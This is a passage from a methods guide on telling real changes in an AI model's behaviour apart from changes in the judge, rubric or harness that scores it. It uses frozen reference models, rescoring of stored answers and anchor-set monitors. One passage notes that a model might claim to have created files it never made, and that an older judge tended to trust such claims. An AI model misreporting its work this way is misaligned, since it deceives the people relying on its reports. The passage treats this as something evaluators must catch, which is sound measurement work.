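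They also compared it with the more common method of subtracting a weighted average of the neighbours. These simulations used shorter records of 100 values and only five neighbours:

| Simulated situation | Averaged reference | Pairwise algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No breaks anywhere: station correctly left alone | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| Breaks only in the neighbours: station correctly left alone | 0.0% | 95.2% |
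| Two breaks in every record: real breaks found | 50.3% | 37.3% |
| Two breaks in every record: reported breaks that were false | 46.0% | 8.5% |

The averaged reference failed every time in the second situation because this version of the method assigns every break in the difference series to the station under test. The pairwise algorithm makes far fewer such mistakes but misses more real breaks. In another set of simulations, the pairwise algorithm found at least as many breaks as the averaged reference once a station had seven neighbours, which is why the target in step 1 is seven.

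Later comparisons gave mixed results. Domonkos reports that a large Spanish project found the algorithm among the most accurate for a region's average trend, except in very noisy data. For individual stations, the project found it notably less accurate than some other methods. An earlier European project rated it much lower, but nine of the 15 temperature networks in that project had only five stations, fewer than the algorithm is designed for. Most AI testers will have even fewer models to compare.

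### Why the roles reverse for AI models

Neighbouring weather stations have the same climate but separate instruments. Two AI models in the same test have separate behaviour but the same instrument, because the tester sends both the same questions through one harness and has one judge score the answers. In the additive model, the record of model A on a given date is

**R(A) = M(A) + J + F + e(A)**

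The judge offset J and the prompt-format offset F carry no label because they are the same for every model. Subtracting the record of model B gives

**R(A) − R(B) = M(A) − M(B) + e(A) − e(B)**

The change of judge cancels out, just as the hot summer did. If B is a frozen model, M(B) stays constant, so any break in the difference too large to be noise is a behavioural shift in A. Since B's behaviour can't change, any change in B's own scores must come from J + F and noise.

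| | Two weather stations | Two AI models with one judge |
|---|---|---|
| What the records share | The region's climate | Judge, rubric, prompt format and harness |
| What belongs to one record | Instrument and site | The model's behaviour |
| What is left after subtraction | Artifacts | Behavioural shifts |
| What subtraction can hide | The same artifact at every station | The same behavioural shift in every model |

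A tester therefore can't run climate software on AI scores and accept the corrected output. The software would find A's behavioural shift in the difference series, treat it as an artifact and remove it, but leave the change of judge in the record. The steps for finding and assigning a break still apply, but the correction needs a different rule.

A tester can also run a frozen model on local hardware and so know in advance which record belongs to the unchanged model. A single comparison can then be enough. Climatologists have no station where the climate is known to have stayed constant, and Menne and Williams need the count in step 4 because any of their stations might have changed.

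The noise is worse, though, because the chance variation in one model's answers is independent of the variation in another's, whereas nearby stations share much of their weather. With a correlation of zero, the formula above gives a difference with twice the variance of either record. Subtraction reduces the noise only if the tester draws new questions for each run and gives all the models the same ones. Some draws are harder for every model, and subtraction cancels that part of the noise.

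### Three models and one judge

Suppose a tester tracks two hosted models, A and C, alongside a frozen model, B. Each run collects 1,000 independent answers per model, and one judge passes or fails them all. Between two runs, all three scores fall:

| Record | Before | After | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hosted) | 72 | 60 | −12 | 2.1 |
| B (frozen) | 70 | 65 | −5 | 2.1 |
| C (hosted) | 80 | 75 | −5 | 1.9 |
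| A − B | 2 | −5 | −7 | 3.0 |
| A − C | −8 | −15 | −7 | 2.8 |
| B − C | −10 | −10 | 0 | 2.8 |

B did not change, so its fall of 5 points must come from the measurement or from noise. C fell by the same amount. The best estimate is that the measurement lowered every score by about 5 points and that A lost another 7 because its behaviour changed. The count from step 4 supports this estimate, since A appears in both of the differences that moved, while B and C appear in one each.

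A's fall of 12 points is almost six times its standard error, so something clearly changed. The evidence that A itself got worse is much weaker. The 7-point change in A − B is only 2.4 times its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −13 to −1. The model's own decline could therefore account for roughly the whole fall or be too small to matter.

Averaging B and C into one reference reduces the standard error of A's own change from 3.0 to 2.5. That helps only if C stayed the same, but C is a hosted model and may have changed too. If C itself had lost 5 points while the judge stayed the same, the averaged reference would drop by 2.5 points, and A's decline would look 2.5 points smaller than it was.

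Reusing the same 1,000 questions is a safer way to reduce the noise. If about 20% of each model's results change from one run to the next, the standard error of A − B falls to about 2 points.

The shared 5 points could come from the judge, the rubric, the prompt format or the harness, because B went through all of them. Telling them apart requires other tests, such as having the new judge score old answers.

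### A public that became harder to please

The same method works on a real record with human judges. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only votes between models with fixed versions, meaning dated snapshots or open weights, and left out 23 models whose names could have come to refer to a new version.

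They gave each of the 2,231 pairs its own baseline and measured how the votes on that pair changed over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, the summer and autumn of 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

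The standard error is large for a sample of more than a million votes because some influences affected all the models in the same week. Ignoring those influences would have given a standard error of 0.07. More votes don't average out a change that every record shares, so the models need to be compared with each other.

Votes for one answer over the other provide such a comparison. The same person judges both answers at the same moment, so a voter who becomes stricter is stricter with both. In 2024, the stronger model's share of these votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when few people voted and the site had few models.

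Chen, Zheng and Zhu then tested whether other models could serve as references. They took 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each one, they estimated how much harsher the verdicts became each month, using only pairs without that model. Then they subtracted these monthly effects from the votes on the model's own pairs.

Before the subtraction, 17 of the 18 models had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average increase was 1.40 points a month. Someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that 17 unchanged models were getting worse. Subtracting the trend in the other models' pairs reduced the average increase by 86%, to 0.19 points a month, although three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

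This result shows that the models shared the drift, but it isn't enough to show that voters caused it. Visitors may also have started asking harder questions, which would affect every model too. The team found a similar trend of 1.57 points after allowing for the prompts' language, topic, length and difficulty. Individual voters also became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 seen over at least a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. These findings point to the voters, but the public data contain no prompt text and identify people only by network address, so some of the change could still come from the questions. The subtraction works in either case because J and F both cancel.

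The raw average on the site would have misled a tester in a different way, because better models and stricter verdicts almost cancelled out. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

### Choosing the reference models

Menne and Williams could draw on more than 7,000 stations. An AI tester pays for every extra model in answers and judging, and may have only one or two. For noise alone, that is nearly enough. If each model's change has a standard error of s and the tester averages m references, then

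**standard error of A's own change = s × √(1 + 1/m)**

With s at 2.1 points, one reference gives 3.0, two give 2.6 and seven give 2.2. No number of references can bring this figure below 2.1, because the noise in A's own answers remains. The main reason to have a second or third reference is to notice when one of them changes.

It matters more that the references react to the judge the same way the service does. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, faced this problem when testing how well models "forecast" past events. A model may score well because its training data contained the outcome, or because it legitimately knows more about recent events. To separate the two, they compare the model's change in score between older and newer questions with the same change for a second model that can't have seen the outcomes. The second model may be better or worse overall,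 since a constant gap cancels out. But if it is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the comparison exaggerates how much the first model gained from seeing the outcomes.

A similar error occurs when a reference scores close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a stricter judge cuts every model's odds of passing (passes divided by failures) by a fifth. A model at 70% then falls to 65%, but one at 95% falls only to 93.8%. If the frozen model in the example had started at 95%, the tester would have estimated the shared change at about −1 point and A's own change at almost −11 points.

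A tester can reduce this problem by subtracting log odds instead of percentages. On that scale, a judge change of this kind is the same size at every pass rate. The choice hardly matters for A and B, because they started at similar rates, 72% and 70%. A's own change is 2.3 standard errors in log odds and 2.4 in percentages. But no scale helps much with a reference that passes nearly everything, because it has too few failures for a change to be measured precisely.

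A reference model that suits the service today may be too weak in two years. If the service, A, improves to 95% while the frozen reference, B, stays at 70%, the same stricter judge will lower B's score by 5 points and A's by 1, so A will appear to have gained 4 points on B. The tester then needs a stronger frozen model and should run it alongside the old one before relying on it.

The Arena record shows that such a chain of references can work. Weighted by votes, the median pair was on the site for 2.1 months, so the 15-month trend comes from many short, overlapping comparisons. The few pairs that lasted at least six months had a smaller trend of 1.10 points a month. Most of them were open models from 2023, so the smaller trend may reflect the type of model as well as the length of the comparison.

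### When a judge change affects models unequally

The subtraction works only if J is the same for every model. If a judge starts to penalize long answers, it will take more points from a wordy model than from a terse one, and the difference left after the subtraction will look like a behavioural shift. The Mistral judge that gave 93% of proposals the same score would cause a different error, pushing all the models towards the same average so that the better ones would seem to decline and the worse ones to improve.

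Comparing the references with each other is a partial check. In the example, B and C fell by the same amount, but the standard error of that comparison is 2.8 points, so the change in the judge could have affected their scores differently by as much as 5 points without the tester noticing. The check is more useful when the references have different writing styles, as long as their scores are not too far apart.

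On Arena, the drift was nearly the same for weak and strong models, at 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest third. It differed more by type of model, at 2.12 for pairs of open-weight models and 1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots. These groups also cover different periods, so the difference may not come from how voters treated them. But a tester who used only open models as references for a commercial service could have subtracted too much drift. If a new judge also changes how answers rank, no single offset describes the change, and the tester has to compare the two judges answer by answer.

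### Several changes on the same date

A difference series can separate a model change from a judge change even if both happen on the same day, as in the three-model example. Li's monitoring system, which watches the product's scores and a set of fixed answers, does not try to separate them. If both alarms go off close together, it reports a judge change, because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. This rule is cautious, but in the example it would report only the judge change and omit A's own loss of 7 points.

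The changed component is harder to identify when two hosted models change together. Suppose the judge stays the same, but A and C come from one provider, which reduces a default setting and so lowers each model's score by 7 points. A − B and C − B both break, but A − C does not. B has the highest count, so step 4 would assign the break to the only model that stayed the same. The tester has to overrule the count because B is known to be frozen. Without a frozen model, the tester could not tell from the three records whether A and C had got worse or B had improved.

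The frozen model itself also needs checking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that answer length was stable for only eight of the 40 frozen models they checked. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew by 5.9% a month, and those from one GPT-4 snapshot shrank by 4.0%. Changes in how the hosts ran the models or in what people asked could explain this. Among pairs of the stable models, the "both are bad" share still rose by 1.16 points a month, so changes in answer length don't account for the whole trend.

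If B had run on a rented server, its 5-point fall could have come from a change in the host instead of the judge. All 12 points of A's fall would then have come from A itself. C's equal fall makes a host change less likely, but only a check on B can rule it out. A tester who runs B locally can do this check by repeating a few fixed prompts before each run and comparing the token probabilities with saved ones.

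### Changes across a whole network

For climatologists, the worst case is an artifact that appears at every station on exactly the same date. Menne and Williams say that comparing stations won't work then, because subtracting one record from another removes the artifact along with the shared climate signal. The United States came close to this in the mid- and late 1980s, when about two-thirds of the sites in its volunteer observer network replaced liquid-in-glass thermometers with electronic ones. The changeover took several years, so many stations still had neighbours with the old instrument.

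Domonkos warns that an averaged reference also works less well when many stations have similar artifacts, because averaging similar errors doesn't remove them. Comparing stations in pairs identifies such cases more reliably. If the whole network has switched, comparing stations with their neighbours doesn't help, but the overlap that WMO recommends still works because it doesn't require neighbours.

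An AI tester should switch to a new judge for all models in the same run. The change is then network-wide and easy to handle, because the judge's offset J cancels in every difference series and the frozen model's own record shows the size of J. If A gets the new judge two weeks before B does, J does not cancel during those weeks, and A − B will have two breaks even though neither model changed. A weather service, by contrast, does better to replace its thermometers gradually, because this keeps some unchanged neighbours for comparison.

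## Separating changes in the judge or rubric from changes in the model

A fall in a frozen model's scores shows that the measurement changed, but not which part of it. Rescoring stored answers narrows this down, because changes to the model or prompt format can't affect answers already written.

### Scoring old and new answers with both judges

Suppose a record falls from 72 to 60 between two runs, and the tester replaced the judge in between. If the tester kept the old answers and can still call the old judge, each judge can score both sets:

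| | Old judge | New judge | Effect of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 72 | 66 | −6 |
| New answers | 69 | 60 | −9 |
| Effect of behaviour | −3 | −6 | |

There are two ways to divide the total fall of 12 points. Going from 72 to 60 by way of 66 assigns 6 points to the judge and 6 to the model's behaviour. Going by way of 69 assigns 3 points to behaviour and 9 to the judge. Neither route is more correct. They differ because the new judge took 3 more points from the new answers than from the old ones, which statisticians call an interaction:

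**interaction = (60 − 69) − (66 − 72) = −3**

The percentage scale can produce a small interaction by itself. If the new judge had cut the odds of passing by the same proportion for both sets, the new answers would have scored 62.7 with the new judge, so the scale explains only 0.3 of the 3 points. The other 2.7 points suggest that the new answers more often have a fault that only the new judge penalizes.

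*OneDayAgent* (2026), a paper on software that lets a model work through long tasks, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a judge, checked whether the files an agent claimed to have made existed, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to trust the claim. If an update made a model more likely to claim work it hadn't done, Gemini 3 Pro would miss much of the decline and Gemini 3.1 Pro would count it.

A tester should report all four scores and both versions of each effect. Here, behaviour fell by 3 points on the old judge's scale and by 6 on the new one's. If there is room for only one number, it should use the scale on which the record will continue, and the tester should choose that scale before seeing the results. Averaging the two versions gives 4.5 points for behaviour and 7.5 for the judge. This splits the interaction evenly but doesn't match the change measured with either judge.

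The report should also give standard errors. With 1,000 answers in each set and judges that disagree on 12% of them, the standard error is about 1.1 points for each judge effect and about 1.5 points for the interaction. An interaction of 3 points is therefore only about two standard errors from zero. The 3-point fall in behaviour under the old judge is no more certain, because its standard error is 1.4 points if 20% of the results changed between the runs.

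The old judge should also rescore the old answers. If it no longer gives them about 72, it may have changed too. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that a fixed model name can't rule out a silent change behind the API unless the provider also returns a fingerprint, a code that identifies the system that answered. Its team checked the fingerprint on every call in the main experiment.

*MLIRBench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about compilers, rescored stored answers from nine models. With the same judge, each model's average stayed within 1.15 points of the original on a 100-point scale. A different OpenAI judge scored every model higher, by 1.21 to 6.67 points, though the top three models kept their order. A tester who measured the effect of changing judges on one model and applied it to another could therefore be wrong by more than 5 points.

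The harness can also create a false difference between judges if it can't parse some of the new judge's replies. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges debate which of two answers was better, and their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't parse a first-round verdict. Measured accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points during the debate for some pairs of judges. But the software hadn't saved the raw replies or counted the ones it couldn't parse, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

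Yang and colleagues also found little reason to assume that a newer judge is a better one. They compared neighbouring versions of MiniMax's models on four sets of judging tasks, and none of the nine comparisons showed a significant gain in accuracy. The scores in the new judge's column of the table therefore reflect a different standard, which is not necessarily the correct one.

### The same table for a rubric change

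After a rubric change, the columns are the old and new rubrics, and one judge does all the scoring. With the same numbers as before, the new rubric lowers the scores of the old answers by 6 points and those of the new answers by 9. The new answers score 3 points lower than the old ones under the old rubric and 6 points lower under the new one. The old column is easier to fill in than after a judge change, because a rubric is a text file that no provider can retire. If the judge and the rubric change together, the table needs eight scores instead of four, so it is better to change one and measure its effect before changing the other.

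Rubric changes can have large effects on pass rates. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had Claude models grade reports on security flaws in simulated cloud systems. To pass, a report had to satisfy every item on a yes-or-no checklist. Six checks written by hand passed 95.8% of the correct reports, while twelve written by Claude Opus passed 4.2%. Most of the wrongly failed reports lacked something the task had never required, such as advice on fixing the flaw. Switching to another Claude model as judge changed these rates by only a few percentage points.

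The choice of judge mattered much more when the rubric used a scale than when it used a checklist. When a report needed the top mark on a scale from 1 to 5 to pass, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. A checklist therefore makes a record less sensitive to a change of judge, but every edit to the checklist needs its own comparison.

A long checklist can be stricter than intended. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and do so independently, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good answers pass them all. The rule for combining the checks also affects the pass rate. In one test, allowing a single failed check raised the pass rate of correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%. If the harness has saved the judge's answer to each check, the tester can measure the effect of a rule change without calling the judge again.

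Those saved answers also help trace a drop in scores to particular checks. Asgari and colleagues divide each failed answer equally among the checks it failed, so an answer that fails three checks adds a third to each of their totals. These totals add up to the number of failed answers. If failures rise from 280 to 340 in 1,000 answers, the tester can see which checks account for the extra 60.

Edits meant to tidy a rubric can also change scores. When Asgari and colleagues asked a model to review a hand-written rubric for gaps and ambiguities, it added new requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Even rewording or reordering a rubric may change scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini and several scoring methods. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied on the raw rubric text than with one that first converted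 the rubric into a fixed specification.

A judge's verdicts may also stay the same when the rubric changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubrics for medical conversations while keeping the answers fixed. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% of pairs did with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed rubrics, so some may have been faulty. Still, a rubric effect near zero can mean that the judge did not apply the new text. A tester can check for this by including a few answers that clearly break the new rule.

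### When the old judge is gone

Without the old judge, the tester can't fill in the 69 in the first table. The OneDayAgent team scored a run at 80.39% in March 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. By July that judge was no longer available to them, so they rescored the March run with Gemini 3.1 Pro and got 77.27%. Changing the judge therefore lowered the score for the same answers by about 3 points.

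According to the paper, its final score of 82.1% under the new judge would probably be higher under the old one. This assumes that the two judges differ on the July answers roughly as they did on the March answers, which nobody can check any more. In the worked example, a tester in this position, with only the scores 72, 66 and 60, would assign 6 points to the judge and 6 to behaviour, without knowing that the old judge would have measured a behavioural change of only 3. The 6 points assigned to behaviour are still a valid measure of the change by the new judge's standard.

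One way to prepare for this is to also score every run with a frozen open-weight judge on local hardware. That judge remains available, so it can always score both old and new answers. It may be less accurate than the main judge, but its standard will not change.

Rescoring stored answers is straightforward when the tester knows the judge has changed. If the provider changes the judge without notice, the tester needs a regular check to detect the change.

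### Li's two alarms

Li's monitoring system, published in June 2026, uses an anchor set for this check. A cheap judge scores every new item from the product, and a more expensive one scores about 30% of them. An e-process, the betting test described earlier, raises a product alarm if the scores fall. A second e-process checks the expensive judge:

1. Before monitoring starts, the tester sets aside 200 answers that people have scored. The judge scores all of them once to provide a baseline.
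2. After every five new items, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
3. The software compares that score with the human one. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, **gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2**. The gap is 0.5 when they agree and smaller when the judge is harsher.
4. The second e-process bets that the average gap has moved away from its baseline. It keeps a separate balance for each measure and direction, which makes ten balances for five measures. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 10%, a balance must grow to 100 times its starting value before the alarm goes off.
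5. If the judge alarm comes first, the system reports a judge change. If the product alarm comes first, the system waits for a set number of items, called the guard window. It reports a judge change if the judge alarm follows within that window, and a product change if it doesn't.

Suppose people gave an anchor 0.75 and the judge originally gave it 0.80. On a scale where 0.5 means they agree, the gap was 0.525. If a harsher judge gives the anchor 0.65, the gap falls by 0.075 to 0.45. If the bet multiplies the balance by 1 plus the fall in the gap, each such anchor multiplies it by 1.075. The balance grows a hundredfold after 64 anchors, which takes 320 new items at one anchor per five items.

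A change in the product can't affect the gap, because the anchors and their human scores stay fixed. But a change in the rubric can, and so can a fault in the software that reads the judge's replies. Any part of the scoring process can therefore trigger the alarm, so the tester still has to check the change log and the hash of the rubric.

### How well the alarms worked

Li tested the system on simulated streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR contains summaries of online posts. The two judge changes, described earlier, were a switch to the more lenient gemini-3.5-flash and stricter scoring instructions, which amount to a rubric change.

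| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge: reported as a judge change | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Lenient judge: reported as a product change | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Strict instructions: reported as a judge change | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Strict instructions: reported as a product change | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| No change: false alarms from the anchor e-process | 3% | 3% |
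| No change: false alarms from a rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The lenient judge's results are zeros partly because the product alarm reacts only to falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them. The strict instructions are the harder test. On HelpSteer2, the number of runs reported as product changes fell from 29 to 18 to 10 as the guard window grew from 50 to 150 to 300 items. A longer window delays reports of real product changes but doesn't require more anchors.

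In half of the 120 runs with strict instructions, the product also got worse, but Li still counts a report of a judge change as correct. On HelpSteer2, 53 of the 110 correct reports therefore left out a real decline. Seven of the ten errors came from the same half, and these reported a real product change but missed the judge change. A tester who gets a judge alarm should rescore the stored answers before deciding that the product is fine.

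The failure with 50 anchors described earlier happened because the product alarm was much faster than the judge alarm. After a simulated drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, the system with 200 anchors took a median of 120 items to raise the judge alarm. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it took a median of 420. The product alarm had usually gone off about 300 items earlier, but the guard window in that test was only 50 items long. The smaller set also detected the lenient judge in only four of 60 runs.

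On HelpSteer2, the rolling z-test raised 60 alarms in runs with a judge change, and 16 of them came before the change. Li also tried a Page–Hinkley test with a carefully chosen threshold. It kept false alarms below 10% but detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

### Why an offset can't correct every judge change

Once a tester knows that the judge changed, the next question is whether adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would make the old and new scores comparable. Zhang and Yang, in their October 2026 study of judges scoring research proposals, describe a judge's score as

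**score = g(w · z + b)**

Here z is the judge's assessment of each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and w is the weight of each criterion. The offset b moves every total by the same amount, and g turns the total into a mark. A new version can change any of these:

- A change of origin alters b. Every total moves by the same amount, and the order of the proposals stays the same.
- A change of order alters w, so some proposals overtake others.
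- A loss of resolution flattens g, so different proposals get the same mark.

An offset can fix only a change of origin. Suppose the old judge weighted soundness and novelty equally. Proposal A has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, B has 4 and 8, and both get a score of 6. If the new judge gives soundness three times the weight of novelty, A gets 7 and B gets 5. An offset, or any other rule based only on the old score, must give A and B the same new score, so it is wrong for at least one of them. A loss of resolution can't be corrected either, because the new judge gives the same score to proposals that the old judge scored differently.

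Zhang and Yang found an example of each. They measured the shifts, in standard deviations (SD), on 48 anchors and on a larger pool of other proposals. New versions usually change which proposals rank in the top 30%, but so does rerunning the same version. The last column gives only the change beyond that noise.

| New judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on the larger pool | Extra change in the top 30% | Main type of change |
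|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 12 points | Origin |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 35 points | Order |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 14 points | Resolution |

The new version of Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. If it judged a service's answers in the same way, a weak model's scores would fall and a strong model's would rise, even if neither model had changed. Adding the average shift back would not correct either record.

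### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls before using it. Both versions score the same anchors several times. The anchors should include sound, flawed and ordinary examples from the same field as the real work. The tester then asks three questions in order:

1. Can the new judge still tell answers apart? If more than half of its scores are the same, or the sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD, it should not be used.
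2. Do the two versions rank the anchors less consistently than each version does when it scores them twice? If so, the tester should rescore the old answers or keep the old judge.
3. Do more than 10% of the anchors switch between acceptance and rejection? If the order is intact, the tester can use the anchors to adjust the scale.

The team set these thresholds after seeing much of its own data, then tested the ones for telling answers apart and for switched verdicts on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash. Both new judges could still tell sound anchors from flawed ones, so the team recommended adjusting the scale.

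But the GPT pair would not have got that far if the ranking question had been applied strictly. The two versions' rankings correlated at 0.85, while repeated runs of each version correlated at 0.89 and 0.92. Qwen would also fail, with 0.61 between versions and 0.68 and 0.70 within them, even though Zhang and Yang classify its change as mainly one of origin. Few new judges may therefore pass the test for a pure offset. A tester who still has the old answers should normally rescore them, which works whether the origin or the order has changed.

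### A monitor with 20 essays

Comparing average scores is a simple way to detect large shifts in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest judge averaged 219 points less than the most lenient, although both judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Correlation measures whether judges rank essays similarly, so it can't reveal that one is much stricter.

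The August 2026 audit also compared five pairs of models, each consisting of an older model and its successor:

| Change of judge | Shift in the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they had no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet family. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability would have seen a 133-point fall and might have blamed its teaching.

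To monitor for such shifts, Sunkavalli had both versions score the same 20 essays and applied a paired t-test to the differences. This detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift between the Opus versions needed about 100 essays. If the differences for single essays have a standard deviation of s and the monitor uses m essays, the smallest shift it will find 80% of the time is

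**smallest detectable shift ≈ 2.8 × s / √m**

In this study, s ranged from 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. With twenty essays, the smallest detectable shift therefore ranges from 29 to 65 points.

Li's system needed about 100 anchor scores to detect a lenient judge whose largest shift was about the same size as the one between the Llama models. It needed that many partly because it tests continuously and for ten possible changes at once, and partly because it compares the judge with people, whose disagreement with the judge varies from answer to answer. The essay monitor removes that variation by comparing each essay's new score with its old one. A tester can do the same with any anchor set by saving the original judge's scores. The human scores are then needed only to find out which judge is closer to what people think.

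A tester who repeats the t-test every week needs a stricter threshold or an e-process.

Changing the rubric's structure also affected the judges differently. When 11 of them gave each essay one overall score instead of five sub-scores, some became harsher, by up to 0.79 SD, and others more lenient, by up to 0.41 SD. The offset between two judges therefore has to be measured again after a rubric change.

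### When anchors no longer resemble current answers

An anchor set measures a new judge's effect on the anchors, which may differ from its effect on the answers in the record. In the first example, a tester using anchors taken from the old answers would have estimated the judge's effect at 6 points, but its effect on the new answers was 9. The tester would have attributed the other 3 points to a change in the model.

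Zhang and Yang found such errors in both directions. The shift measured with their anchors was too large for Gemma (0.30 SD, compared with 0.11 in the larger pool) and too small for GPT (0.45 SD, compared with 0.73). Anchors can also miss a problem if they cover a different subject. The Mistral version that gave nearly every proposal the same score could still tell good code from bad, so anchors about code would not have revealed the problem. Li tested a favourable case, in which the anchors and the new items came from the same dataset.

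Anchors also become less useful for checking a judge as models change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges trained on answers from one generation of models. Most had difficulty judging answers from newer models but judged those from older models fairly well. A judge could therefore keep scoring old anchors correctly while becoming less reliable on current answers.

The tester should therefore add current answers to the anchor set regularly, perhaps every three months, as long as the existing anchors indicate that the judge hasn't changed. Adding them after an unnoticed change would make the altered judge the new baseline. The tester should also keep using the old anchors so that consecutive sets overlap.

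Choosing anchors by their old scores can create a false shift. Suppose a judge passes 70% of answers. When it scores the same answers again, it fails 10% of those it had passed and passes 23% of those it had failed. Across all the answers, these changes cancel out and the pass rate stays at 70%. But if the tester picks 50 passes and 50 failures as anchors, the second run will pass about 45 of the first group and 12 of the second. The anchors' pass rate will rise from 50% to about 57%, so the judge will seem more lenient even though it hasn't changed.

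Testing organizations have the same problem when they ask this year's raters to rescore old exam papers, which is called trend scoring. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found that the usual paired t-test doesn't work when the old scores determine which papers go into the sample. They instead have some papers scored twice in the first year and, for each original score, compare the second scores from that year with the scores from the later year. Someone testing an AI model can have the judge score every anchor twice at the start, or avoid the problem by choosing anchors at random.

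### When human standards move

Human scores are not a perfectly stable reference either. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one idea in both rounds without telling them. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings varied so much that a change of less than 4.4 points in one person's rating could have been noise.

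The study also tested a system that used first-round ratings to choose better ideas for the second round. The system's apparent improvement disappeared once Zhang and colleagues subtracted the change in the repeated idea's ratings. This is a good reason to include a repeated item, but it isn't strong evidence that standards had risen, because the average change could have been zero. Subtracting such a noisy estimate could also have hidden a real improvement.

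People may also change their criteria in response to the answers they see. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed developers doing this while grading model outputs, and suggested that developers may need to grade again whenever the outputs change. A new model can therefore change the standard people apply to it, which makes a change in the model's behaviour harder to separate from a change in the graders.

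Since an anchor's human score stays fixed, a change in people's standards can't set off Li's judge alarm by itself. But if the tester updates the rubric to match the new standards, the judge's scores will start to differ from the old anchor scores, and the alarm will register this as a fault. Li recommends having people rescore the anchors from time to time. A tester who does this should mix old and new anchors without marking which is which. If the old anchors' scores have changed by more than the usual variation between human graders, the new human scores are on a different scale and need their own entry in the change log.

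## Separating changes in prompt format or test software from changes in the model

Rescoring stored answers can isolate the effect of a change of judge but not a change of prompt format, because the format affects what the model writes. If a tester replaces "Answer with one letter" with "Explain your reasoning, then give a letter", the stored answers can't show what the model would have written under the new instruction. The tester has to run both formats on the same model version.

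The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes errors that the research group Epoch AI fixed in two problems of a very hard mathematics test in January 2026. One error was in the grading software, so Epoch regraded the solutions it had saved. The other was in a problem's wording, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%, and only two solved it. Epoch didn't rerun the weaker models, so their scores on the 48 private problems could still be off by one problem, or about 2 points.

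Stored replies are enough to test harness changes that only affect how replies are processed, such as a new answer parser or a new rule for time-outs. The model has to generate new replies if the prompt wording, sampling options or tools change, or if the token limit is raised.

If both formats run on the same 1,000 questions and the results differ on 20% of them, the format effect has a standard error of 1.4 points, by the same formula as for an overlap between two judges. The old model version has to be available for this, because an effect measured only on its successor may not apply to it. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares image-reading models with children, reports that one system prompt raised InternVL 8B's score on a reasoning task by 12.7 points and lowered the smaller InternVL 2B's by 20.3.

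### The Wording Effect study

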